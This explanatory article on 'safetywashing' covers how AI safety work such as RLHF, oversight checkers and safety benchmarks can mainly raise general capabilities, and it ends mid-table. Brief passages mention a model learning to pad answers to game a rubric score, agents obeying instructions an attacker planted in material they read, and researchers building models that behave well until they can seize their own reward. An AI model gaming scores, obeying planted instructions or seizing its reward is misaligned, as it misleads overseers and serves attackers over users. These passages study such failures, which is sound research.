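# Safetywashing: how safety claims can cover AI capability work, and what that does to exemptions for safety research

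## What safetywashing means

Safetywashing is presenting work that makes artificial intelligence (AI) systems more capable as work that makes them safer. Suppose a company trains a larger AI model than its previous one and tests both for truthfulness with questions that invite common misconceptions. The larger model has absorbed more facts, so it answers more of the questions correctly. It also does better at mathematics, law and reading, for much the same reason. The company then announces that the new model is more truthful and therefore safer. But nobody at the company did anything specifically for safety, and any developer who trained a model of that size could have expected a similar gain.

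*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a study of the tests researchers use to measure safety, describes a real instance. Some questions in a test called BBQ reveal whether a model relies on social stereotypes. They come with a passage that leaves the answer open, so a model that answers with a stereotype shows its bias. For other questions, the passage gives the answer. These mostly test reading comprehension, and BBQ's creators included them for comparison. Google DeepMind nevertheless reported its models' higher scores on the comprehension questions as a safety result. Ren and colleagues call this a mistake and do not allege deceit.

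### Capabilities, training and compute

General capabilities are what a model can do across tasks such as reasoning, knowledge and coding. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, tie the term to accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning on typical problems and decision-making in typical environments, so it does not cover every task that could be defined mathematically. Safety is a separate property. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define a safe system as one that is unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or malfunction. More capability can improve safety by reducing a model's blunders, but it can also reduce safety by making the model more useful to someone with bad intentions. Hendrycks and Mazeika draw a comparison with people, who can be knowledgeable and quick-witted without being honest or kind.

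Developers produce these abilities by training a model instead of programming them by hand. A modern AI model is a network of numerical connections, and training adjusts the numbers, example by example, until the model performs well. The first stage, pre-training, is the most expensive. The model processes billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio, which according to Bengio and colleagues takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In the second stage, post-training, developers refine the model, for example by rewarding the answers that people prefer. Many safety techniques belong to this stage, as do many techniques for making a model better at mathematics or programming. Running the finished model to get an answer, called inference, also takes computing power, and recent models solve harder problems when developers let them use more of it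 for intermediate reasoning.

"Compute" means the computing power used to train, test or run models, and people in the field often measure it in chip-hours. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable models, although laws set their own thresholds for which companies count. Few companies are frontier developers because building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

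More compute tends to raise a model's scores on many benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) at once, including those described as safety tests. Ren and colleagues found this pattern in around half of the safety benchmarks they examined.

### From greenwashing to safetywashing

The word "safetywashing" spread from a short post on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. In the post, *Safetywashing* (1 July 2022), Scholl proposed the word by analogy with greenwashing, in which companies misleadingly present themselves or their products as better for the environment than they are. Scholl's main example was a two-acre butterfly preserve that the oil company Chevron owns in southern California. Citing a book critical of Chevron, Scholl wrote that the company spends little to maintain the preserve and many millions on television advertisements about it, but allowed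 that this claim might be misleading. Scholl reasoned that as AI safety attracted more money and attention, more people would have a motive to misleadingly present their projects as safety work. Scholl pointed to a new company that planned to train models to operate every software interface in the world and described this as the "safest path to general intelligence". As Scholl understood the company's argument, the work would gather feedback about what people want. Scholl guessed that the project did more harm than good, but admitted knowing nothing about it beyond the company's website.

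Scholl may not have been the first to use the word. Scholl had searched for earlier uses and found little, but one commenter on the post remembered hearing "safety-washing" often among people who worked on AI ethics in 2018.

In *Beware safety-washing*, published in January, Vaintrob (2023) added a second comparison, to "humanewashing", the use of rustic farm pictures and the words "humanely raised" on packages of meat from industrial farms. Vaintrob was concerned about companies that overstate their commitment to safety. They might choose whichever approach to safety suits them, or use the word "safety" for some other quality that the public wants from AI. In Vaintrob's view, the harms include a false sense of security and a weaker incentive for companies to earn a reputation for safety, since they already have one.

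Both posts concern appearances. In a 2024 paper at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, Ren and colleagues defined safetywashing in a way that researchers could try to measure. On their definition, it occurs when people misconstrue a technique as safety research although it does not contribute disproportionately to the safety properties of AI systems. Calling a technique safety research can therefore be safetywashing even if the technique raises a safety score, because it may raise everything else by as much.

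### Research, benchmarks and reputations

People now apply the word "safetywashing" to research, benchmarks and companies, and each use requires different evidence. Research is safetywashing when it is presented as safety work but doesn't improve safety more than it improves general capabilities. Checking this requires measuring both before and after applying the technique. The complaint about a benchmark is that models' scores on it track their general capabilities, and checking that requires scores from many models. Such a benchmark misleads people only when someone reports its results as safety progress, which is why Ren and colleagues describe benchmarks as "liable" to be used for safetywashing.

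A company can also safetywash its reputation by claiming to take more care than it does. The evidence for this complaint is the company's conduct. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, made this kind of complaint about the AI developer Anthropic. In comments that appear in AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. No benchmark could settle that dispute, because a company might publish excellent safety research and still break its promises. It might also keep every promise while its safety team mostly produced capability gains.

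Research and benchmarks can amount to safetywashing without any intent to mislead. People's motives do not affect whether a technique disproportionately improves safety or whether a benchmark's scores follow capabilities. Ren and colleagues write that people can exploit the vagueness of "AI safety" in this way "intentionally or not", and they describe three routes. Companies report flattering safety scores for public relations, and researchers describe capability work in terms of safety to appeal to grantmakers. The third route, which they call "safety by association", requires no deliberate strategy. Readers assume that a paper is about safety because a safety team or a famous safety researcher wrote it.

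That assumption is easy to make because the two fields are close. An episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) suggested that AI safety was like an imaginary "fossil fuel community" in which oil companies and environmental activists all went to the same parties. Sincere people can also mislead themselves. One commenter on Scholl's post had left a well-paid job to work on AI policy as a trainee in the European Parliament, and later concluded that their real aim had been to "do something which looks like contributing to AI safety".

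Intent matters more for company claims, because accusing a company of misleading the public usually implies that it knew better. But a company's motives can be mixed. Scholl's other example of greenwashing was the hotel sign that asks guests to reuse their towels. Scholl guessed that such signs do a little good on balance and that some of the people who put them up earnestly care, but suspected that hotels would care less about wasted water if utilities cost less.

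### Differential safety progress

The idea behind "disproportionately" is differential safety progress, meaning improvement in safety properties beyond what comes with general capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika explained it by comparing two ways of improving a model, illustrated below with invented numbers. Suppose that among existing models, each extra 10 points of capability come with an extra 8 points on some safety test. A developer starting with model A can either add a safeguard that leaves general capabilities unchanged, which gives model B, or train a larger version, which gives model C.

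| Model | Capability score | Safety score | Safety score that capability alone predicts | Differential safety progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (starting point) | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| B (safeguard added) | 50 | 58 | 50 | 8 |
| C (larger model) | 70 | 66 | 66 | 0 |

Model C has the best safety score in the table, but the trend predicts all 16 points of its gain from its capability. Model B gained only 8 points, none of which the trend predicts. An announcement that gave only the safety scores would make Model C look like the greatest advance.

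The last column matters for two reasons, even though users of model C do get a model that passes more of the test. First, model C's gain would probably have arrived anyway. Companies have strong commercial reasons to make models more capable, so work that merely adds to this effort only brings the gain forward. Second, the 20 extra points of capability have effects that the safety test does not measure. A model that knows more chemistry may give students more accurate answers and also be more useful to someone who wants to make a weapon. Hendrycks and Mazeika call a gain in general capabilities that results from safety work a "capabilities externality"; a plainer name is "capability side effect". They claim only that the effect of such gains on overall safety is mixed, which makes them harder to count as progress, not that the gains are bad in themselves.

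Improvements like model B's do exist. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents (models that use tools and carry out multi-step tasks), concludes that capability and safety improvements are only partly correlated. An agent that uses its tools correctly may still obey instructions that an attacker has planted in the material it reads. Training aimed at safe behaviour reduced such weaknesses substantially more than growth in general capability would predict. The review synthesises other people's experiments on agents, so it does not show how often safety work in general achieves the same.

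### The disputed boundary of AI safety

All of this assumes some agreement about which properties count as safety, but there is none. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) identify three current conceptions of the field in *What Is AI Safety?*. On the Safety Conception, a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce any kind of harm from AI systems. The Catastrophic Conception restricts the field, wholly or mainly, to catastrophic risks from future systems. On the Engineering Conception, work counts to the extent that it applies the methods of safety engineering, the discipline that identifies hazards in engineered systems and estimates their likelihood. A study of racial bias in today's chatbots therefore belongs to the field on the Safety Conception but is marginal at best on the Catastrophic Conception. A proposal to license models according to their training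 compute counts on the Safety Conception but not on the Engineering Conception.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend the Safety Conception. They argue that it shows what work on social harms and work on catastrophic harms have in common. They also argue that it would do more to reduce harm, because a field's boundaries influence which projects get priority and which experts policymakers consult.

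Harding and Kirk-Giannini classify a project by its aim, whereas Ren and colleagues look at its measurable effects and want safety research to pursue goals that are empirically separable from general capabilities. The two tests give different results for scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise models that know more than their supervisors. Harding and Kirk-Giannini list it among the established kinds of research on preventing harm. Ren and colleagues found that scores on its usual benchmarks correlate closely with general capabilities, and concluded that many of its methods "tend to be repackaged approaches to general capability enhancement". These descriptions could both be accurate, since researchers may work on oversight to prevent harm and mainly produce models that answer difficult questions better.

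Other critics accuse the whole frontier safety agenda of safetywashing. AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), an opinion piece on the British government's summit at Bletchley Park, quotes Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology, who calls a "safe frontier model" an oxymoron. The piece argues that attention to speculative existential risks distracts from documented harms, and that building safety into a model makes it only superficially safe, because harm arises from how the model interacts with people and other systems. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) make a related complaint about what they call "safety revisionism". Traditional safety engineering measures a system against a level of risk that society has accepted. They argue that AI developers still use the discipline's vocabulary but have dropped this threshold.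 By these standards, even model B in the table might not count as progress, since an 8-point gain doesn't show whether the model is safe enough for any particular use.

### When the charge is unfair

The term "safetywashing" is easy to misuse because opposed camps can use it against each other. One reader replied to Vaintrob that the comparison with greenwashing fails in an important way, because outsiders can measure a company's carbon emissions but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety. The reader feared that people would use the term to attack anyone who favoured a different approach, and gave the example of a researcher who finds the arguments that AI will cause human extinction weak and works on the dangers of existing systems. That researcher is trying to make AI safer, but people who reserve the word "safety" for extinction risk could still accuse them of safetywashing. Vaintrob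 accepted the concern.

Work that improves both safety and capabilities is especially open to the charge of safetywashing. Suppose a fourth model, D, has a capability score of 60 and a safety score of 66. The trend predicts a safety score of 58, so D shows the same differential progress as model B, with a capability gain of 10 points as a side effect. A critic who looks only at the capability gain could call the work safetywashing, but it may well fall outside Ren and colleagues' definition. Hendrycks and Mazeika would prefer that safety researchers avoid such side effects where they can, but they also warn against setting safety and capabilities against each other. A safety property can also be important even if its benchmark scores rise with capabilities. Ren and colleagues conclude only that a real safety property that improves with scale will probably keep improving, so researchers may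 do more good elsewhere. A researcher could ignore this advice about priorities in good faith.

The developers of model D can defend themselves by publishing both scores and the trend. If model C's developers published the same data, it would show that their announcement of safety progress was wrong, even if they made it in good faith.

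## How safety research can make AI more capable

Safety researchers study how models learn from feedback, how people can check a model's answers, and what happens inside a model when it produces them. A developer who wants a more capable model needs to know the same things. Safety research can therefore have capability side effects (gains in general capabilities).

A safety method may, as a side effect, teach a model something new or help users draw on abilities the model already had. It may also make a product so attractive that investors pay for more capable models later. The dispute over reinforcement learning from human feedback, a safety technique that became a standard part of commercial AI, is largely about which of these effects occurred and how large they were.

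### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give the kind of answers that people prefer. The researchers who developed it in 2017, including Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, first used it on simulated robots and Atari games. OpenAI later applied it to GPT-3, a language model it had trained to predict the next word in internet text. A model with only that training often fails to do what the user asks. In one example that OpenAI selected, the prompt was a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, and GPT-3 replied with more requests for stories. After RLHF, the model began to tell the story.

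Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. The model produced several answers to each of a further set of prompts, and the contractors ranked them. From these rankings, on about 33,000 prompts, the team trained a second model to predict which answer a person would prefer. This reward model gives each answer a single number as its score.
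3. GPT-3 answered about 31,000 more prompts. The reward model scored the answers, and a training algorithm adjusted GPT-3 to earn higher scores. No human judged the answers at this stage.

A model that pursues the score alone may drift towards strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains in its account of the standard method. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, training then tries to maximise the average of

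*r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* × KL

where *r* is the reward model's score, KL measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, and *β* sets the weight of the penalty.

OpenAI called the resulting models InstructGPT. The smallest had 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, while the largest version of GPT-3 had 175 billion, yet the contractors preferred the smaller model's answers. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. InstructGPT also did better on some safety measures. On tasks where the answer should have relied only on the supplied text, it made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When the prompt asked for respectful answers, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. It did not improve significantly on two tests of bias.

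Training the largest InstructGPT to achieve these gains took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that RLHF had made models more helpful to users than a hundredfold increase in size would have. They also concluded that, at least for the tasks of OpenAI's customers, spending more on alignment (making a model act as people intend) was more cost-effective than training larger models. InstructGPT and GPT-3 are now far behind the frontier, but the comparison shows why a company with no interest in safety would have wanted RLHF.

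Whether InstructGPT was more capable than GPT-3 depends on the measure. RLHF lowered its scores on several academic tests, including reading comprehension and translation, which the researchers called an "alignment tax". They recovered much of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training data into the RLHF training. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) suggests that the training "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but users could not easily draw out. Customers may not have cared whether the abilities were new or unlocked. OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on its paid service for software developers and described this as the first use of its alignment research in a product.

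OpenAI warned that training models to follow instructions may also make them easier to misuse. When instructed to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT produced more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size.

By 2026, RLHF had become one part of a larger training process. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes developers repeatedly updating the preference data, the reward model, the safety policies and the prompts used for evaluation. Another language model may now make the comparisons that people once made, which costs less but can pass on that model's biases. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published recipe for training language models, required no new human judgements. Its developers took prompts from HH-RLHF, a public collection of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers, but left the preferences out of the training and used an existing open reward model to produce every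 score. Any developer can now download and use the results of work that once required a team of contractors.

### Did RLHF speed up commercial AI?

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in November 2022. Analysts estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. Some people in the safety community concluded that alignment researchers had helped start a race between AI companies. Christiano (2023) defended alignment researchers' work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* and argued with critics in the comments.

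Christiano had seen RLHF as a first step. Researchers would build a basic way of learning from human judgement, see how it failed and then work on those failures. Without a working version, he argued, they could not easily test their ideas about what would go wrong. More ambitious proposals for supervising advanced AI use the same components. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, whose verdict supplies the reward.

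Discussing the downsides of RLHF research, Christiano wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He argued that imitating good answers worked nearly as well, and that commercial developers would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered to them. He also noted that safety researchers were a small share of the field and were not trying to accelerate it. Holding back useful AI, he added, might only postpone progress, and investment might arrive later but more suddenly if people underestimated what models could do.

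One critic replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. The critic argued that earlier chatbots had failed commercially mainly because their makers could not stop them from saying controversial things. RLHF gave companies that control, so the same technique that made the product safer also made it viable. The critic also doubted that others would soon have done the same, because apart from OpenAI, only Anthropic had built its own RLHF process, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI. Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it had a free and convenient chat interface and a stronger underlying model than the original GPT-3.

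The available comparisons partly support each side. The contractors preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time over a version of GPT-3 that had only imitated their answers. That is a substantial advantage, but the imitating model had learned from only about 13,000 prompts, and a company could have collected more or better examples. OpenAI's later models text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 offer another comparison, since the company used RLHF only for the second. Christiano had seen tests in which text-davinci-003 had a real but modest advantage, but one commenter pointed out that the two models may also have differed in their original training data.

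The critic later cited "Sydney", the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023, and thought its conduct made it unviable as a product. Someone else had guessed that Microsoft trained Sydney without RLHF. Another commenter thought that poor training was to blame even if that guess was right, because Sydney repeated itself more than other models trained without RLHF.

Both sides also estimated the acceleration, with guesses ranging from days to months. The critic guessed that ChatGPT had brought about $10 billion of additional investment into AI, in a year when total investment was perhaps $200 billion to $500 billion. Christiano guessed that without the release of ChatGPT, highly advanced AI would have arrived one to four weeks later. The critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks, partly from expecting the new money to go disproportionately to companies trying to build such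 systems. These figures are for ChatGPT as a whole, and the critic attributed at least half of its impact to RLHF. Christiano guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI by a few days.

### Oversight that supplies training signals

Training with rewards depends on telling good answers from bad ones. Safety researchers need the same ability to catch a model that gives plausible but wrong answers, especially on subjects that its supervisors do not understand well. Suppose they build a checker that finds subtle errors in long computer programs. A company could use it to block faulty code. It could also have a model write a hundred versions of each program, score them with the checker and train the model to produce more like the best ones, which would make the model a better programmer. Ren and colleagues had this kind of result in mind when they described many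 methods of scalable oversight as repackaged capability work.

Developers already have reliable checkers for some tasks. In mathematics and coding, they often use "verifiable rewards", which an automatic test can calculate, for instance by comparing an answer with a known solution. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) contrasts these with reward models like those used in RLHF, which apply to many more tasks but require preference data and can be opaque. Essays, advice and research plans have no answer key, so a better way to judge them would let developers use reward training more effectively on such work.

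One current method of training models on open-ended tasks uses a rubric, a list of explicit criteria. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes how a language model judges an answer on each criterion and how developers combine the results into one reward. Because the method depends heavily on the quality of the judge, developers have a commercial reason to want better oversight. But the benefit of further improvements may be limited because, as the paper's title suggests, training can tolerate some errors in the rewards. If that holds for a given task, a more accurate judge might help a good deal in catching rare, dangerous answers but add little to the model's average performance.

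Many of these checkers did not come from safety research. Answer keys and software tests are ordinary tools, and companies would want better rubrics for commercial reasons alone. Attributing a capability gain to oversight research would require showing that the research produced a better signal than developers already had.

### Evaluations that become training targets

An evaluation consists of tasks and a way to score them. A developer can use those scores as rewards in training, and rubrics have already moved from testing to training this way, according to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*. For example, a rubric for medical advice might give points for addressing the question, not inventing a dose, and saying when to seek urgent help. An evaluator adds up the points to report how safe and useful a model is. A developer who uses the same points as rewards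 will get a model that gives better advice, including on matters that have little to do with safety.

Training a model on the rubric may also make the rubric a less reliable measure of the model's advice. The model may learn to add a sentence about urgent help to every answer, whether or not it makes sense, so that its score rises faster than the quality of its advice. Developers can reduce this problem by testing on prompts that they keep out of training. *Rufus-Air* did so at every fifth step of the training run, using prompts from the Arena-Hard benchmark. But a benchmark can influence development without supplying any training data, for example if a company tries twenty versions of a model and keeps the one with the best score.

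Safety researchers also build artificial examples of dangerous behaviour to study it. They might train a model to behave well until it has a chance to seize control of its own reward. Christiano listed such experiments among the most promising kinds of future work. A commenter objected that the most realistic examples would rely on the same sources of ability as a future dangerous system, so building them could advance capabilities. The objection applies mainly to experiments that need new abilities. Researchers who train an existing model to misbehave in a narrow setting may learn a great deal without making it better at planning.

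### Interpretability and model design

Interpretability research studies how a model's internal calculations produce its outputs. Safety researchers hope to use it to detect deception or hidden behaviour. Engineers can use the same findings to learn which parts of a model contribute to its performance and what a rival design lacks.

There was little sign of this in early 2022. In the fifth post of the series *Pragmatic AI Safety*, Hendrycks and a co-author wrote that such research was having no impact on capabilities. They made an exception for a broader sense of "understanding models", which would include research on how performance grows with size. A company can use that kind of research directly to decide how to spend its compute.

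A counterexample appeared by the end of that year. Interpretability researchers at Anthropic had described induction heads, mechanisms that let a language model spot a pattern earlier in a text and continue it. Other researchers were looking for an alternative to the transformer, the standard design for language models. They tested existing alternatives on a small task based on induction heads, found that they did badly, and built a new design, called H3, to fix this. They also used an older memory test, so they might have found the same weakness without the interpretability work. The case shows that a finding about existing models can guide the design of new ones, but it does not show that interpretability has contributed much to the leading models.

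### Automated alignment research

Automated alignment research uses AI systems to do the work of alignment researchers. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) considers it very important because human alignment researchers are "too scarce and slow". Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity.

The potential side effect is larger here than in the other cases, because the company is building a system that can do research. An AI system that studies alignment has to read papers, propose hypotheses, write code, run training experiments and interpret the results, as capability researchers also do. A company could therefore move the system from safety work to making models more efficient without changing it. If AI systems then improve the next generation of AI systems, a gain in research ability could lead to further gains.

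Capability research and alignment research overlap only partly. Capability researchers can often tell whether an idea worked by checking a benchmark score or how well a model predicts text. An alignment researcher may need to find out whether a model only appears to behave well, and there may be no comparable score for that. An AI system could therefore be excellent at capability research and mediocre at alignment research. If the system was built to help with alignment, that would be a bad result for safety, because it would advance capabilities more than alignment.

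Carlsmith's essay does not measure how much the two sets of skills overlap. To do so, researchers could give a range of AI systems matched tasks from both fields, with similar time and compute, and have experts grade the results without knowing which system produced them. If systems that did well in one field nearly always did well in the other, an "alignment researcher" would be a general AI researcher assigned to alignment. Researchers could also train a system on alignment tasks alone and measure how much better it became at capability tasks. This second experiment would be more informative because it would show the effect of the safety work itself.

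The effect on capabilities also depends heavily on whether a company applies an existing model or develops a better one. For AI systems that would do research in moral philosophy, Hendrycks recommended using existing capabilities and avoiding advances in general research ability. The same approach would reduce the capability gains from automated alignment research, but it could leave safety researchers with weaker tools than their colleagues elsewhere in the company.

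Dual-use research of this kind complicates attempts to slow AI down. Carlsmith argues that an international agreement that allows alignment research to continue is harder to design than one that simply halts progress. Research into better algorithms is also harder to monitor than access to compute. Whether a particular automated project counted as safety work would depend on the agreement's definition.

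### The rule proposed by Hendrycks and Mazeika

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* recommends that researchers measure how much a method improves a safety property, such as the ability to detect unusual inputs, and how it affects a proxy for general capabilities, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image recognition test. A method passes if it improves safety relative to general capabilities (differential safety progress). The paper advises more cautious researchers to also look for methods that leave general capabilities roughly unchanged.

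Hendrycks and Mazeika criticized training models on the kind of human preferences RLHF uses. People prefer smarter models, they argued, so a model that learns what users like in summaries or computer code will tend to become more capable in general. They suggested modelling more basic human values instead, such as friendship and knowledge. They similarly divided truthfulness into accuracy, calibration (confidence that matches how often a model is right) and honesty. Because accuracy is a capability, they advised safety researchers to concentrate on calibration and honesty.

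InstructGPT shows a problem with the second measurement. A researcher would have found a small loss of capability using academic language tests, but an enormous gain in usefulness by asking customers. The rule works best when researchers choose several capability measures before they see the results and include tasks that people pay for.

In the 2022 series, Hendrycks and a co-author also judged how far individual research areas were likely to raise general capabilities. Some seemed to have little or no such effect:

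| Research area | What researchers do | Expected effect on general capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | Make a model flag inputs unlike those it has seen before | Little, since most methods leave the model itself unchanged |
| Calibration | Adjust a model's stated confidence to match how often it is right | Little, since many methods do not alter its accuracy |
| Trojan detection | Search for hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off | Little, since the techniques are specific to trojans |
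| Robustness of image models | Train a model to withstand images altered to fool it | None or negative, since the training can lower ordinary accuracy |
| Power-averseness | Discourage an AI agent from gaining more power than it needs | Negative, since the agent has fewer options |

These are judgements from 2022, made by experts who were recommending the areas they judged. The effect on capabilities also depends on the specific method. Methods for resisting altered images rarely helped with ordinary ones, but examples that people wrote by hand to trick language models did seem to improve general capabilities. A lie detector might help developers find and draw out knowledge that a model was not using. Research that has little effect on capabilities can still increase sales, because customers will pay for a system that fails less often.

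### Is the side effect an acceptable price?

Some researchers think that safety work needs new capabilities, because certain dangers appear only in advanced systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika answered that many important problems could be studied with existing models, and that other people would advance capabilities anyway, so safety researchers could wait and use the results. This advice is easier to follow in some fields than in others. A researcher can add an anomaly detector to a finished model, but someone studying how learning from human judgement fails needs a model that learns that way.

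Christiano claims that others would soon have developed RLHF anyway. If so, the researchers who developed it first did less harm, but also less good. One commenter concluded that the work must then have been neutral at best. Christiano replied that doing something sooner, and in a different way, still matters, and that the size of any harm has to be compared with the size of the benefits.

As an invented example, suppose that safety researchers develop a method a year before anyone else would have, and that its commercial success brings dangerous AI systems forward by three weeks. Society then has three weeks less to prepare, but safety researchers have an extra year to study the method and build on it. Developing the method early is worthwhile only if that extra year of research adds more protection than the three lost weeks of preparation would have.

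The benefits of RLHF are also open to doubt. Christiano acknowledged that most of the follow-up work had not gone well with models the size of GPT-3 and seemed to work only with later ones. Researchers could perhaps have worked on something else until others developed RLHF. Christiano considered this the most compelling argument against the value of the early work, but still thought it had been worthwhile overall.

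Several kinds of evidence would help settle such cases. Most directly, a developer could train two copies of the same model with equal compute, one using the safety method and the other using the best ordinary alternative. Differences in safety, general capabilities and commercial usefulness would then be due to the method. Evidence about timing could come from other companies' records, which might show that teams with no connection to the safety researchers were already working on the same idea. To assess the benefit to safety, researchers could list the later safety results that used the method and ask which would have been possible without it.

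Nobody can rerun 2022 without ChatGPT, so estimates of how many weeks it sped up AI development will remain guesses. But a developer can run the two-model experiment on a new method before releasing it. Until someone does, the decision that a side effect is acceptable will often be made by people who work for the company that profits from it.

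## When safety benchmarks measure capability

An experiment on two copies of a model can show what a single safety method did. Companies usually announce finished models, which are harder to judge because each differs from the last in size, training data and much else. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a proposal for testing people and AI systems together, notes that major developers often present benchmark scores as indicators of safety progress when they release models. How well the scores indicate that progress depends on how much they would have risen anyway as the models became more capable.

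In 2024, Ren and colleagues measured this for dozens of benchmarks. They mainly tested openly available models, such as Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, which are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. The individual figures are therefore dated, but the method works for any set of models, and researchers have since found similar patterns in newer models.

### How to calculate a capabilities correlation

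The calculation starts with a table of scores, *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each of twelve capability benchmarks. These include MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MedQA (medical exam questions). Scores vary more on some benchmarks than on others, so Ren and colleagues rescaled each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A rescaled score of 1 means that the model scored one standard deviation above the average for that benchmark.

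The next step, principal component analysis, gives each benchmark a weight. It chooses the weights so that the models' weighted totals differ from one another as much as possible, while keeping the overall size of the weights fixed. Models that do well on one capability benchmark usually do well on the others, so the totals run from generally weak models to generally strong ones. The list of weights is called the first principal component, PC₁, and the total for model *i* is its capabilities score:

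Capabilities score*ᵢ* = (*B* · PC₁)*ᵢ*

Ren and colleagues did this separately for 27 base models, which have only gone through pre-training, and 26 chat models, which developers have also trained to follow instructions. This single component explained 78.3% of the variance in benchmark results for the base models and 70.8% for the chat models. Among the chat models, the scores ranged from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen-1.5 model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. The scores are only relative. Zero is the average for the set, so adding stronger models would change every score.

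The last step compares the models' capabilities scores with their scores on a safety benchmark:

Capabilities correlation = corr*ₘₒ��ₑₗₛ*(Capabilities score, Safety benchmark score)

Here "corr" is Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models, not on the size of the gaps between their scores. Ren and colleagues report it as a percentage, after reversing safety scores where necessary so that higher always means safer. At 100%, the capability and safety scores put the models in the same order, and at −100% they put them in opposite orders. At 0%, models that rank higher in capability have no overall tendency to rank higher or lower in safety. A correlation of 80% does not mean that capability accounts for 80% of the safety score.

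As a check, they correlated safety scores with training compute, which they could find or estimate for 21 of the 26 chat models. This check does not depend on the choice of capability benchmarks, and it gave similar results in most of the areas where the correlation with capabilities was high.

### A worked example

The table below gives the scores of five invented models on two invented safety benchmarks. One is a quiz about common misconceptions, and the other tests whether the model resists attempts to trick it into giving harmful help. Rank 1 is the lowest score.

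| Model | Capabilities score | Rank | Misconceptions quiz | Rank | Resistance to tricks | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | −3.1 | 1 | 31 | 1 | 62 | 3 |
| Q | −1.4 | 2 | 44 | 3 | 48 | 1 |
| R | 0.2 | 3 | 40 | 2 | 81 | 5 |
| S | 1.6 | 4 | 58 | 4 | 70 | 4 |
| T | 2.7 | 5 | 66 | 5 | 55 | 2 |

When no two models tie, the formula for Spearman's correlation is

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

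where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. With five models, the denominator is 5 × 24 = 120.

On the misconceptions quiz, only Q and R are out of order, each by one place. The squared differences add up to 2, so *ρ* = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, or 90%. For resistance to tricks, the ranks differ by 2, 1, 2, 0 and 3. The squares of these differences add up to 18, so *ρ* = 1 − 108/120 = 0.1, or 10%. A developer who trains a model more capable than T can expect a high score on the quiz without doing any safety work, but has little reason to expect one for resistance to tricks.

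Five models are far too few for a real study. They can be ranked in 120 orders, and 5 of those would give a correlation of 90% or more by luck. Larger samples can mislead too. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, audited four safety benchmarks for AI agents. One safety score had a correlation of 85% with MMLU among the first nine models they tested, but only 16% among 20. Two safety scores also seemed to trade off against each other, with a correlation of −64% among seven models, but the correlation was 2% among 18.

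Ren and colleagues' sample of 26 chat models is larger, but eight of them are different sizes of Qwen-1.5. Models from one family share much of their training, so the sample provides less independent evidence than 26 unrelated models would.

### Which benchmarks tracked capability

There is no natural cutoff for when a correlation is too high, but Ren and colleagues offer two comparisons. Among chat models, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. Students' math scores on the SAT and ACT, two American college admission tests, correlate at 81.5%. A safety benchmark whose correlation with capabilities falls in this range is hard to distinguish from another capability benchmark. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low.

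The main results for chat models were as follows:

| Area | Benchmark | What earns a high score | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with preferences | MT-Bench | Conversation that a judge model rates highly | 78.7% |
| Alignment with preferences | Chatbot Arena | Answers that users prefer to another model's | 62.1% |
| Scalable oversight | GPQA | Correct answers to graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
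| Scalable oversight | QuALITY | Correct answers about long passages | 88.8% |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | Choosing the truth over a common misconception | 81.2% |
| Ethics | ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| Ethics | Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
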